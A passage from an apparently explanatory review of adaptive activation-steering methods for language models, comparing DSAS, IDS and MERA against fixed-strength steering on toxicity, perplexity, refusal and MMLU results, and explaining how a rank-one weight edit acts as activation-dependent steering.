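| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The results are clearest with CAA, where DSAS reduced both toxicity and perplexity in all three models and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. With LinEAS, DSAS reduced toxicity but raised perplexity, so some of the reduction came from using more of the allowed increase in perplexity.

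One example shows where the benefit comes from. The researchers steered a model away from bananas instead of toxic language, then gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With ordinary CAA, the continuation turned into a programmer's question about creating a "User" class, but with DSAS it remained a story about an old man, even at twice the overall strength.

On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, CAA with DSAS removed the bananas, but the text then described the monkey living in a file and moving to another file. DSAS protected the unrelated story but did not make steering less damaging to the text that steering was meant to change.

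The same approach worked on an image generator. DSAS blurred pictures of a chosen object, such as a banana, and left most others sharp. It usually blurred the whole picture rather than just the object, because it couldn't reliably locate the object.

### Results for IDS

Vogels and colleagues tested IDS on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They measured the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, with negative scores when steering made things worse. IDS averaged 0.55 across the models and three tasks with written answers, compared with 0.32 and 0.27 for fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5. Perplexity was slightly higher with IDS, at 4.7 compared with 4.3 and 4.6.

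The comparison tested only those two fixed strengths, and IDS's advantage over them was uneven. On the refusal task, a fixed strength of 1 corrected almost as many answers as IDS (0.84 against 0.86) and gave lower perplexity in all six models. A fixed strength that suits the task can therefore match the adaptive rule.

IDS also steered more strongly overall than the fixed push. In Gemma 2 2B, on a task about short-term rewards, its average strength across layers and tokens was four times that of the fixed push, and it did much better (0.22 against 0.02). On refusal, its average strength was one and a half times that of the fixed push, and it did no better (0.92 against 0.93). A stronger fixed push, or one at more layers, might have closed some of the gap.

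MERA, an adaptive method tested in the same experiments, failed. It pushes each activation up to a threshold, which the researchers had set using a spam-detection task. On the refusal task, perplexity with MERA reached 18.1 in Gemma 2 2B and 27.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7.9 and 5.4 with IDS. An adaptive method with a badly chosen threshold can damage a model's output, as a fixed push can.

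### Adaptive steering built into the weights

A change to a model's weights can also act as steering with a variable strength. Suppose someone adds the matrix ukᵀ to a layer's weights W, where u and k are vectors. The layer then computes

(W + ukᵀ)h = Wh + (k·h)u.

The second term is a push along u with strength k·h. This strength is large for activations that point along k and zero for those at right angles to it, so the weights determine where the push applies. A November 2026 analysis of an edit that GPT-6 Astra made to a small Qwen model found that the edit amounts to steering whose strength depends on the current activations. Such an edit needs no extra code at run time, but it can still push too hard if u is too long or if k·h is large on the wrong text.

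### Whether adaptive methods remove the trade-off

In the comparisons that tuned the fixed strength properly, changing the strength as the model runs improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. In the DSAS sweep, MMLU accuracy and fluency still fell as the strength increased. At a strength of 1, DSAS preserved more ability than ordinary steering but left slightly more toxicity, and removing that toxicity required a higher strength.

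Adaptive methods rarely add enough computation to be a reason to avoid them. For an activation with 4,000 numbers, the DSAS classifier needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token at each steered layer, while multiplying the activation by a single full-sized weight matrix takes about 32 million. Limiting guidance to an interval saves time. Preparation is the greater burden. DSAS needs a third set of examples, of text that steering should leave alone, although 32 sentences were enough in these tests. StTP and StMP need a boundary that separates both neutral and good text from bad text.

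Changing the strength as the model runs involves more settings, which gives researchers more chances to find a combination that happens to suit their test. A fair comparison would tune the fixed strength as thoroughly, including the choice of layer, and then test both methods on new prompts.

Adaptive methods can be easier to use safely once they are set up. In the StTP and StMP experiments, the fixed push worked well at its best setting but got much worse after small changes in layer or coefficient, while StTP and StMP worked over a wider range. The wider range helps because an operator can't retune the strength for every prompt. But StTP and StMP each have their own α, which the operator still has to choose by the same two steps.
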